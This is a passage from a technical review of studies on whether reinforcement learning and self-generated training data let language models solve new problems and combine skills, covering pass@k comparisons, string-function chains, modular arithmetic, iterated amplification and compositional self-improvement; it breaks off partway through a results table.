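Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined RL with a small amount of imitation. They first sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model, instructed to check its work midway and consider a second method, then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. They trained the weaker model to imitate these solutions, then applied ordinary RL. They repeated this cycle three times.

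The new method raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved between them. The new method solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Cai and colleagues show that 256 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, so the base models may already have been able to solve some of the 226. But chance alone wouldn't explain gaining 226 problems and losing only 38.

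The base models' scores are suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 got 17% on AIME 2024 with 256 attempts, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 got 83% in Wu and colleagues' tests. If the set-up held the base models back, for example by limiting answer length, part of the gain from reinforcement learning could come from learning to finish answers within the limit. The paper also gives two different single-attempt scores for the same trained model on MATH500, 63.9% and 46.1%.

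Even if the gain is real, RL may not have caused it. Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the teacher's solutions without RL, and both of the earlier comparisons found that imitation alone can widen a model's range. If imitation produced the gain, the new finding would be that so few solutions were enough. A few dozen worked examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of test problems, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps the habit of checking its work.

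### Larger models

Most of these comparisons used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues later ran a preliminary comparison with Magistral Medium, a much stronger model that Mistral trained with RL alone in 2025, and say their conclusion still holds. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 questions and lost 23 out of nearly 3,000, a much smaller change than in the ProRL models.

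We can't infer much about frontier training from these studies. Developers of the strongest models rarely release the version from before RL, and many finished models have been through several rounds of both imitation and RL. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero by RL alone but used a mixture for R1, so comparing R1 with its base model wouldn't isolate the effect of RL. Frontier developers may also use far more RL, on more varied tasks, than any of these studies did, so a small model's failure to gain new solutions from a few hundred updates is only weak evidence that a frontier model would fail too.

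### Does one success in a thousand count?

At large k, a model can get correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RL promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. A model that guesses less could score lower at large k without losing any ability.

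Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. In these small samples, the base models' successes were no more likely to be lucky than the trained models'. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck probably explains some of the base models' lead on AIME, but not the whole pattern.

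The choice of benchmark may matter more. Qwen2.5 7B solved 96% of MATH500 problems within 256 attempts, so after RL it could solve at most about 19 more, but it could fail on any of the 481 it had solved before. The base model never solved DELTA's pattern puzzles, so RL could only improve its results there. Yue and colleagues and Sun and colleagues can therefore both be right about the problems they tested.

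The line between a rare success and an ability is also arbitrary. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the base model would solve every problem if given unlimited attempts. Any claim that RL added or removed a solution therefore depends on a chosen limit, such as 128 or 16,384 attempts. A success rate of one in a thousand takes many attempts but is usable if a program can check the answers, whereas without a checker the correct answer is hard to pick out from the wrong ones.

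Comparing pass@k before and after RL also does not show whether a solution goes beyond the training data, because it only compares the trained model with its base model. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, that solution may already combine skills in a way that no training text did. Yue and colleagues' findings, taken at face value, would then mean that pretraining produced the new combination and RL made it reliable.

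Reliability also determines which longer combinations of skills a model can complete. Suppose a task needs five skills, and a model succeeds at each 10% of the time, independently. It completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate for each skill to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time on a single attempt. By the pass@256 standard, RL has given the model the ability to do the task, even though the model already had all five skills.

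## Reinforcement learning on skills built by the experimenter

The base model's rare successes are hard to interpret because nobody knows which skills or combinations of skills it learned in pretraining. Some researchers therefore teach a model the individual skills before applying RL. They know what the model learned and which combinations it practised in their own training, but not what pretraining contained.

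Yuan and colleagues report that RL taught a model to chain functions it had learned one at a time. In *Select and Improve*, however, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report that RL made a model's chains longer but did not help a model that had never seen a chain of the kind they tested.

### Twenty-five string functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 short Python functions that change a string of letters. One removes adjacent duplicate letters, so "aab" becomes "ab", and another puts brackets around every character. Each function has a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model can't guess what the function does from its name.

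They first taught the functions to Llama 3.1 8B individually, using rejection fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on its own correct answers. They showed the model a function's code and an input, had it reason to the output ten times, and kept the correct answers, except on problems it got right every time. Then they deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 116,000 or so examples, so it had to learn what each function's name stood for.

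For the RL stage, Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising what particular pairs of functions do. One copy of the model trained on single functions, another on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a third on both. The prompts contained no code, and the model received a reward only for the correct final string.

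The copy trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. The two copies trained on pairs improved on chains longer than any in their training, with accuracy rising from 5% to around 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four.

These are large gains, but the scores are still low. A model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, should get 73% of three-function chains right. String length probably explains part of the shortfall. Several functions double or repeat their input, so a later function may receive a much longer string than the 3 to 10 letters the model learned it on.

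RL on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. Before RL, the tested model ignored the chain in more than half of its answers, for example by working out only one function, and misread how the functions fitted together in more than 35%. RL on single functions barely changed this. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the chain, and most of its remaining failures were errors in applying a single function.

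So the model had learned to read the problem properly. It's less clear how much of this ability was new. Nested functions are common in Python code, and Llama 3.1 must have seen many of them in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 116,000 examples with one function each may have taught the model to expect only one, much as single-operation examples in Liu and colleagues' prompts led models to carry out only one operation. In that case, RL on pairs partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with their code in the prompt, would help show whether it already had this ability.

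### From strings to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice chaining string functions helps with Countdown, the puzzle about reaching a target number. They taught some models the basic skills of both tasks, then applied RL to string problems only. The table shows accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers.

| Basic skills taught | RL on string problems | Countdown accuracy |
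|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Complete failure |
| Strings and Countdown | None | About 17% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | About 20% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% |

With four numbers, the model that had practised pairs got about 6%, and the others were close to zero.

In Countdown, the solver has to search for the right operations, whereas a string problem states them. The model therefore seems unlikely to have transferred a specific routine for nested functions. It may have learned something more general, such as to keep working after the first step. Llama 3.1 can add and subtract, so the complete failure in the first row suggests that narrow training on strings probably hid abilities the model once had. This makes it more plausible that some of the gain from RL came from recovering those abilities.

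The sampling results are harder to explain as RL merely making common answers more frequent. On chains of five functions, the model trained with RL on single functions and pairs beat the pre-RL model by about 4 percentage points with one attempt each and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts each. On single functions and pairs, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it did in Yue and colleagues' comparisons, so Yuan and colleagues also attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of problems.

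### Imitation on the same problems

Practice on two-function problems wasn't enough by itself to teach the model to solve three-function chains. Yuan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same problems, using rejection fine-tuning instead of RL. The model repeatedly attempted the problems and learned to imitate its correct answers. Its accuracy on three-function chains improved by less than 1%.

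Rejection fine-tuning and RL both use which of the model's own answers were right, but rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers, while RL also makes them less likely. This may matter a good deal when a model has a strong tendency to make the same mistake, such as ignoring all but one function.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a similar difference in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved early on, then levelled off, and it made many invalid jumps that resembled shortcuts. With RL, the model concentrated on valid steps and solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when given far more attempts.

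Abdulsalam and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3 4B, a pretrained language model, on Boolean circuits. The model first became better at single rewrites and then learned to merge several into one. For example, "A or (B and false)" simplifies to "A or false" and then to "A", and merging the two rewrites gives "A" in one step. After RL, the model found valid solutions with merged steps within 16 attempts, whereas before RL it had rarely produced them in 1,024. The merged steps also worked with new variables and in one pattern that training had never required.

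These results concern a model that imitates itself, so they are compatible with the finding that a model can gain new solutions by imitating a stronger model.

### Arithmetic with relabelled numbers

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and arithmetic in which the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. The numbers get new random labels in each problem, so "e10" might stand for 7. This makes it harder for the model to rely on arithmetic from pretraining. Each problem gives a list of operations and either the starting number or the result, and asks for the other.

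A solver can work forwards through the operations, which is easier when the starting number is known, or backwards from the result, which is easier when it isn't. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, always on problems with two to five steps. They then applied RL, either to problems of the same length or to problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on new problems with six to nine steps.

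| Solutions seen in fine-tuning | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods initially chose between them at random. Within about 40 updates, RL taught it to choose the method that suited the problem. It also became better at carrying out the methods, but this took longer and happened only when the RL problems were harder than the fine-tuning problems.

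A model trained on only one method never learned the other. RL on longer problems raised the backward-only model's accuracy at finding the starting number from 39% to 96%, but its accuracy at finding the result stayed at about 12%, barely above the 9% expected from guessing among 11 numbers.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested composition by joining problems into chains, with each answer becoming an input to the next problem. They fine-tuned one model on ordinary problems and some two-part chains, and another on ordinary problems alone. They then trained both with RL on chains of three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, but the other didn't improve at all, even though it had learned the skills the parts required. They conclude that RL can extend a model's ability to compose skills but doesn't create it from scratch, which they acknowledge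 is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Whether the model that failed was learning "from scratch" depends on what counts as a single skill. An ordinary five-step problem is already a chain, because each operation uses the previous result. By Yuan and colleagues' standard, this model had seen plenty of composition before RL. But its fine-tuning had never included a problem that names the answer to one problem and uses it in another. The experiment therefore shows that practice with one kind of chain doesn't guarantee success with another, which is a narrower conclusion than the claim that RL can't teach composition.

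### Practising parts and practising wholes

Sun and colleagues report another negative result with OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that generates problems from 40 templates, each intended to require one strategy. They trained Qwen models on separate strategies, then tested the models on problems that required combining those strategies. The models improved clearly on harder versions of familiar problems but showed only limited improvement on the combined problems.

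OMEGA's combinations are also harder than a chain of functions, because applying the skills one after the other isn't enough. In one example, a model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that compared the real roots of the two polynomials would find none in common, because the first has only 1 and the second has 2 and −2. To solve the problem, a model has to adapt the idea of a common divisor to a new kind of object. A model could fail to do this and still be good at compositions like f(g(x)).

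Yuan and colleagues instead suggest that the failure in OMEGA arose because training never rewarded composition. Their own model also failed on chains of functions when it had practised only single ones.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this explanation more systematically. They represent each task as a graph in which every point is one use of a skill and every arrow carries a result to a later step. This gives three levels of dependence between steps:

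- In a single-skill chain, the model repeats one skill, such as inserting numbers into a list.
- In a multi-skill chain, it alternates between skills, such as inserting and deleting.
- In a branch-merge graph, it works on separate branches and later combines their results.

The first two levels used five common data structures, including lists and search trees. Suppose the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3], whose positions are numbered from 0. It must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], and finally [2, 5, 4, 3]. Each step depends on the list the previous step produced.

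For the third level, the model repeatedly splits a list in half and summarises each piece, partly to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. If the halves are (−3, 2) and (4, −1), the best runs inside them sum to 2 and 4, but the best run overall is (2, 4), which crosses the middle and sums to 6. To find it, the model needs the best run ending at the last number of the left half and the best run starting at the first number of the right half, which it may have worked out much earlier in its answer.

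He and colleagues used RL to train one copy of Qwen3 4B on single operations and another on whole tasks. Training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30. In the chains, length meant both the initial amount of data and the number of operations.

Practice on single operations often made the model better at them, but it helped only slightly on single-skill chains and little or not at all on multi-skill chains. On the branching task, accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as problems grew. Practice on whole tasks improved performance on them at every level, and the model did about as well on single operations as the copy that had practised only those, or better. He et al. found the same asymmetry on multi-skill chains with OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

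Both copies received 30 updates, but a whole task contains several operations, so the copy trained on whole tasks practised each skill more often. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap on multi-skill chains, since both copies ended up about equally good at single operations. On the branching task, however, the model was already close to perfect on single operations before RL. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt is correct, so the copy that practised single operations can't have learned much. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what useful practice on single operations would do.

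### Why the asymmetry might arise

He and colleagues explain part of the asymmetry with a bound. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-step practice problems. Then

chance of failing a chain ≤ C × ε

Here C measures how well the practice problems cover the situations that arise in chains, where a situation is a skill together with its input. Each situation's ratio is the expected number of times it comes up in a correct chain divided by its share of the practice problems, and C is the largest of these ratios.

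For a chain of 20 steps, C is 20 if practice perfectly matches what happens in the chain. An error rate of 0.5% then guarantees that at most 10% of chains fail. But if a situation occurs once in every chain and makes up only 1% of practice, C is at least 100, and the guaranteed limit on failures rises to at least 50%.

In the worst case, a model can do well on the individual steps and still fail every chain, as when each chain inserts the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list and the model always makes a mistake inserting 20.

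Switching between skills can increase C, because deleting may produce lists that rarely appear when the model practises inserting. When a task branches, the model must also choose between several possible next steps. Single-step practice never includes this choice, so the bound gives no guarantee.

In the opposite direction, the first step of a chain is a single-skill problem. If a mistake there always ruins the final answer, a model that rarely fails on chains must rarely fail on first steps, so it should also do well on similar standalone problems.

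This is a useful account of how practice on parts can fail to transfer, but it doesn't show that transfer must fail. It also assumes that the model always acts the same way given the same skill and input. That assumption didn't hold for Yuan and colleagues' model before RL on pairs, because the model often ignored a function that it could apply well when the function appeared alone.

### Is branching harder than length?

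He and colleagues conclude that coordinating distant results is harder than working through a long chain or switching skills. But some of the extra difficulty may come from the branching task requiring more operations. A chain of length 30 contains 30 operations, while the branching task on a list of 30 numbers requires 147: 30 leaf summaries, 29 splits, 29 merges and 59 steps that assemble the results.

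Park and colleagues' experiment with Countdown also suggests that branching isn't always the hardest structure. They sorted solutions by the shape of the calculation and found that RL helped models with larger puzzles and with shapes missing from training. The models mastered shallow, balanced shapes such as (A + B) × (C − D) before deep, lopsided ones, even though these balanced shapes have two branches that must merge. They remained unreliable on shapes that lean to the right, such as A/(B − C/D), which require planning ahead, but not on equally deep shapes that lean to the left. So the order in which a model must write out the calculation seems to matter as well as the number of branches.

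### How far the training carries

In He and colleagues' study, models that practised whole tasks could also solve problems longer than those they had practised, though accuracy fell as problems grew, most sharply on the branching task. He and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions written by a program. Fine-tuning worked well at the practised lengths, but its performance dropped sharply on longer problems, while RL's dropped less. The comparison covers only multi-skill chains. The written solutions also followed fixed templates, so more varied demonstrations might have taught the model more.

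The trained model also kept its advantage when He and colleagues changed the shape of the data, for example by making search trees more or less balanced. It gained much less on tasks that required a new skill. After training on search trees for single numbers, for instance, it improved only slightly on trees for points in a plane, which also require splitting a set of points along a chosen direction. Training directly on trees for points helped much more.

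A small test with tool use showed the same asymmetry. He and colleagues trained one model on requests that needed a single function call and another on requests that needed several. Only the model trained on several calls did well on both kinds. But many of these calls are independent, such as looking up the weather in different cities, so a model can make them without passing a result from one to the next. The model trained on single calls may have just learned to stop after one. Stopping early is a practical problem, but it is weak evidence about composition in the strict sense.

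### Can the results be reconciled?

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Yuan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues in OMEGA, and He and colleagues all found that RL on separate skills did little to improve performance on combinations of them. But separate practice was enough for most of DELTA's bouncing-ball simulations. In those, the model wrote programs, which track intermediate results as they run, whereas in He and colleagues' tasks the model had to track every intermediate result itself. Whether separate practice is enough may therefore depend on the form of the task.

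The disagreement is about what must come before RL on combinations. Yuan and colleagues' model improved even though its fine-tuning data contained no chains, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model did not improve.

Earlier exposure to composition could explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues controlled which functions the model knew but not whether it had seen functions nested inside each other, and it almost certainly had, because it was pretrained on code. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining data and found that new strategies emerged only if pretraining had organised the single rewrites into procedures that RL could compress. This supports the view that RL needs some composition to build on. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, Qwen2.5, must also have seen multi-part problems in pretraining, so exposure alone doesn't explain why it failed. Fine-tuning may have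 suppressed what it knew, since the model went through the same 2,048 examples, all in a fixed layout, 20 times.

Difficulty seems to me too large a difference to ignore, and it is the easier one to test.

Yuan and colleagues started RL with pairs of functions, one step beyond the single functions their model knew. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts, each with up to two steps. If their model almost never solved these chains, RL had almost no correct solutions to reinforce.

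The small number of possible answers makes this worse. The answer is one of only 11 numbers, so eight blind guesses include a correct one 53% of the time. RL then rewards whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guess. A model is very unlikely to guess one of Yuan and colleagues' strings, so a reward there nearly always meant that the model had carried out the chain.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, who found that RL strengthens a model's reasoning and extends it to harder problems when the training problems are slightly harder than those in pretraining. Both results on chains fit this pattern. The two-part examples in fine-tuning showed the model how to compose, but they also brought chains of three to five parts closer to what it could already do, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

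A further experiment could use RL on two-part chains to train a model that saw none during fine-tuning. If the model improved, the original jump was probably too large. If it still failed, the case that it needs prior examples would be much stronger. The experiment should ideally use the same model as Yuan and colleagues, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model was about a fifth of the size and they trained it with LoRA, which did worst on new combinations in Berthon and colleagues' experiment.

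On current evidence, a model probably needs both some familiarity with the form of a combination and practice problems that it can occasionally solve. Pretrained models are often familiar with the form of ordinary tasks, because people write about many problems with two or three steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) increases the supply of suitable practice problems by joining existing ones into harder ones whose answers a program can still check. This lets a model practice on whole tasks without requiring people to write them.

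## Models that build harder training examples from easier ones

*Composition-RL* joins problems whose answers a program can check. Without such a check, a model can still produce training answers for problems it can't yet solve if someone can split each problem into parts it can solve. The model answers the parts, a rule combines the answers, and the model trains on the result as if it were a solution to the whole problem. If this works, the model learns to solve the whole problem in one step, and that problem can then become part of an even larger one.

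### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of this for tasks too complex for people to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a transit system. In its method, iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. It starts by answering at random, so at first it can only learn what the person could answer alone. Its answers then begin to help the person with slightly harder questions. AlphaZero improved in a similar cycle by playing board games against itself, but the rules of a game determine who won, and iterated amplification has no such outside standard.

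Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one task, the model sees a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must say where an item ends up after many moves. To follow 12 moves, the algorithm asks where the item is after six, then where *that* item would be after six more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification consulted the algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because splitting a problem is much easier to learn than solving it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks in the same way.

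### Training on slightly harder problems

A simpler method skips the splitting and relies on models often being able to solve some problems slightly longer than any they were trained on. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 14 million parameters on short problems with correct answers, had them answer 50,000 slightly longer ones, trained them on those answers, and repeated the cycle.

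| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Range reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 digits | Over 120 digits | None |
| Addition, normal order | 10 digits | About 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and voting |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Voting |

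Addition is easier with the last digit first because each new digit then depends on only a small, fixed part of the input. On the last three tasks, training without filtering failed because wrong answers in one round led to more wrong answers in the next. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". It is a form of model collapse, in which a model deteriorates by training on its own output.

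Neither filter needs the correct answers. Most wrong answers were too short, often because the model had skipped steps, so the length filter discards answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. For voting, Lee and colleagues trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if nearly all of them agreed on it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, single models averaged 31% accuracy, but when at least four of five models agreed on an answer, it was right 93.3% of the time. After seven rounds, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit products was 13.7% without filters and nearly perfect with both.

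These are impressive results for length generalisation, but the models didn't combine skills in new ways. The initial multiplication examples showed every step of the procedure, and the researchers supplied the harder problems in a suitable order. The method also works only if the model already generalises a little. When the examples gave only final products, models did too poorly on slightly larger multiplications for their answers to be useful as training data.

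### Joining the answers to smaller problems

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, went back to splitting problems, but used the model's own answers to the parts and studied when the method breaks down. Each round has five steps:

1. Take a problem larger than those the model can reliably solve, along with a supplied way to split it.
2. Have the current model answer each part. If a part depends on an earlier answer, fill in the one the model gave.
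3. Join the answers into a label for the whole problem.
4. Discard labels that fail a filter, which may look at the problem and the model's answers but not at the correct answer.
5. Train the model on the remaining labels, mixed with some of the original easy problems so that it doesn't forget them.

The next round uses larger problems. A joining rule A is valid for a problem x with parts x₁ to xₘ if correct answers to the parts always produce the correct answer to the whole. With f* for the correct answer, this condition is

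A(f*(x₁), …, f*(xₘ)) = f*(x)

Shin and colleagues used three artificial tasks and transformers about the same size as Lee and colleagues'. In grid navigation, the model writes a route through a row of rooms connected by corridors. The rule joins the routes through the single rooms and inserts the moves along each corridor, so the full route is always correct if the parts are. In the addition task, the rule cuts both numbers into blocks and writes the sums of the blocks side by side. In the third task, the model must find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule cuts the string in two, finds the longest run in each half, and takes the longer one.

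The table shows average accuracy on problems larger than any in the initial training. For addition and longest run, where the rule can fail, the last column gives results with a filter.

| Task | Initial training | Test range | Starting model | After training on its own direct answers | After training on joined answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 1 room | 2–13 rooms | 0% | 0% | 80.9% |
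| Addition | 3–7 digits | 8–23 digits | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Longest run | 6–10 symbols | 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 75.9% | 97.6% |

The zero for addition is surprising because Lee and colleagues' models reached about 70 digits by training on their own direct answers. Shin and colleagues also tried that method, adding one digit per round and filtering by length. Their models learned nine-digit addition but nothing longer in 16 rounds, because most of their ten-digit answers had the right length but the wrong digits, which a length filter can't detect. The difference may be due to the starting data, since Lee and colleagues began with 2 million examples of up to ten digits, and Shin and colleagues with 250,000 of up to seven. Models trained on joined answers from that smaller starting set reached at least 97% accuracy at every length up to 23 digits. Joining answers depends less on how far a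 model can generalise by itself than training on direct answers does.

### Wrong parts

One wrong room makes the whole route wrong, so final accuracy depends heavily on the starting model's accuracy. A model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms ended with 80.9% accuracy on 2–13 rooms, while one that initially solved 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

In the weaker model's first round, about 21% of the single-room routes in its labels were wrong, and 38% of its two-room labels were wrong, as expected if the errors were independent (1 − 0.79² ≈ 0.38). Once the problems reached 13 rooms, 77% of its labels were wrong, compared with 5% for the stronger model. Even the stronger model solved only 47% of the 13-room problems after training, a steep decline that its average does not reflect.

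### A wrong joining rule

For addition, the rule works as long as no carry crosses from one block to the next. To add 1133 and 2244, the model works out 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and the rule joins these into 3377, which is correct. To add 1160 and 2245, the model correctly works out 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, but the rule joins these into 33105. The correct sum is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should be carried into the left block.

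Without a filter, 61% of the labels were wrong in the first round and 84% in the last. Almost all the errors came from carries, which have more block boundaries to cross in longer numbers. The model improved at first and then got worse, ending at 33.5% accuracy on 8–23 digits and 11% on 23 digits.

The filter discards any problem in which a block other than the leftmost has a sum with too many digits. With the filter, accuracy rose to 93.7% overall and 80% on 23-digit problems.

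The filter also removed every training sum with a carry across one of its own block boundaries. The final model could still add such numbers, so it clearly went beyond what the joining rule could do. A model that failed on all such sums would have scored at most 23.3% on the longer test sums, because only that share avoid these carries when split into blocks. The training data still contained carries *inside* blocks, and the model apparently learned to carry at other positions too.

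### Answers that the labels never contain

The model didn't make a similar leap in the longest-run task. Suppose the two parts of a string are 01111 and 11200. The whole string contains six 1s in a row, but the rule answers four because it can only return the longest run found within either part. Discarding strings whose first part ends with the symbol that starts the second removes the incorrect labels, but it also leaves the model with no correct examples of runs longer than those in its initial training data.

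Shin and colleagues tested the models on strings where a run crossed the middle. When the run was three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero with or without the filter. Overall accuracy was still 97.6%, because such runs are rare in random strings.

They also prove that training may do little to correct this kind of failure. A model that never gives answers outside the usual range loses only 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy when 0.1% of the training problems need such answers, and it loses nothing when none do.

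### Bash commands and multi-step questions

Shin and colleagues then applied the method to pretrained models from the Qwen3.5 series. Commands in Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, are easy to join into a pipeline because the symbol "|" passes the output of one command to the next. For example, `head -5 | sort -r` takes the first five lines of a file and sorts them in reverse order. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on 119 single commands, then trained it on pipelines of two, three and four commands.

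In the first round, 91% of the joined labels were correct, compared with 8% of the pipelines that the model wrote directly. After three rounds, the model scored 83% to 94% on pipelines of each length from two to six commands. It never scored above 11% when trained on its own direct answers.

Some of this gain probably came from recovering an ability that fine-tuning on single commands had suppressed, as may also have happened with Yuan and colleagues' model. Before the first round, the model answered about 70% of multi-step requests with a single command, and one round of training on pairs mostly fixed this.

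The experiment also excluded 30 commands from the training pipelines, though the model kept training on them individually. Average accuracy was 88% on pipelines with none of these commands, 73% on those with one and 46% on those made up entirely of them. As with "jump" in SCAN, the model was worse at combining commands it had trained on only individually, but it didn't fail completely.

The experiments on multi-step questions used MuSiQue, a dataset that breaks each question into steps. Asked what year the issuer of the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, for example, the model first names George III and then gives the year of his death, 1820. The model could consult a set of passages, and at test time it had to answer the whole question at once.

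After three rounds, models trained on joined answers scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than those trained on their own direct answers. The labels were much less reliable than in Bash. In the first round, 45% were correct for the 2-billion-parameter model and 65% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The smallest model improved least, as expected from the grid results.

### A starting point for reinforcement learning

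Joined answers can also prepare a model for RL on problems it never solves, even if many of the answers are wrong. Shin and colleagues trained a small transformer on chains of one or two string functions, mostly taken from Yuan and colleagues' study, then applied RL to chains of five. The model had still not solved any of these longer chains after generating 80 million tokens.

They then briefly fine-tuned another copy on joined answers to 512 problems, of which 77% were correct. This raised accuracy to 11.5%, and RL raised it further, to 19.2%, with half as many generated tokens. On short Python programs that chain three functions, ordinary RL already worked, and the extra step mainly reduced the number of tokens needed. With that step, the model reached 55.6% on half the token budget, while RL alone needed the full budget to reach 54.3%.

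This fits the earlier evidence that RL needs practice problems a model can occasionally solve. But the string model still did much worse than it could have. The original model, without any further training, got 77.3% of the five-function chains right when a program gave it one function at a time and passed along each answer. It could already apply the functions well enough, but had trouble managing the chain by itself.

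### Choosing which skills to combine

In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of which skill combinations a model should practise. They labelled existing instructions with the skills each one needs, recorded which skills occur together, and used this to build a tree in which related skills share a branch. Their method, STEPS, adds skills to a combination one at a time, preferring those that differ most from the skills already chosen. It starts with nearby branches and gradually widens the search so that the combinations still make sense.

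GPT-4.1 then writes a task and a solution that need all the chosen skills. One task is to find the dimensions of a safe-deposit compartment, which must add up to 24 and multiply to 160, and to write code that checks and stores them.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,000 such examples and tested them on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The table shows scores for versions that the models' developers had already trained to follow instructions.

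| Model | Before | Random combinations | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.2 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 10.3 | 29.0 |

STEPS was clearly better than random combinations but barely improved on the original models. Base models gained much more. In one experiment, a model trained on single-skill examples scored −22.8, and adding 500 two-skill examples raised its score to 23.9. Wei and colleagues see this as a threshold in learning to combine skills. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the two-skill examples, while the single-skill ones appear to come from an existing collection, so the gain may be due to better answers in the training data.

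WildBench also doesn't separate skill combinations that were in the training data from those that weren't. And because GPT-4.1 combines the skills, the results show what a model can learn by imitating a stronger one, but not that it can extend its own abilities.

### How much the splitting rule contributes

In Shin and colleagues' experiments, the researchers supplied the split, the joining rule and the order of difficulty. For addition, they also had to know that carries break the joining rule. The researchers could therefore have done much of the composing, while the model learned only to reproduce the results.

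To help measure this, Shin and colleagues compared the trained model with the starting model. At test time, they gave the starting model the problem split into parts, let it answer them, and joined its answers with the same rule. The trained model received only the whole problem.

| Task | Starting model, with the split | Trained model, without the split |
|---|---|---|
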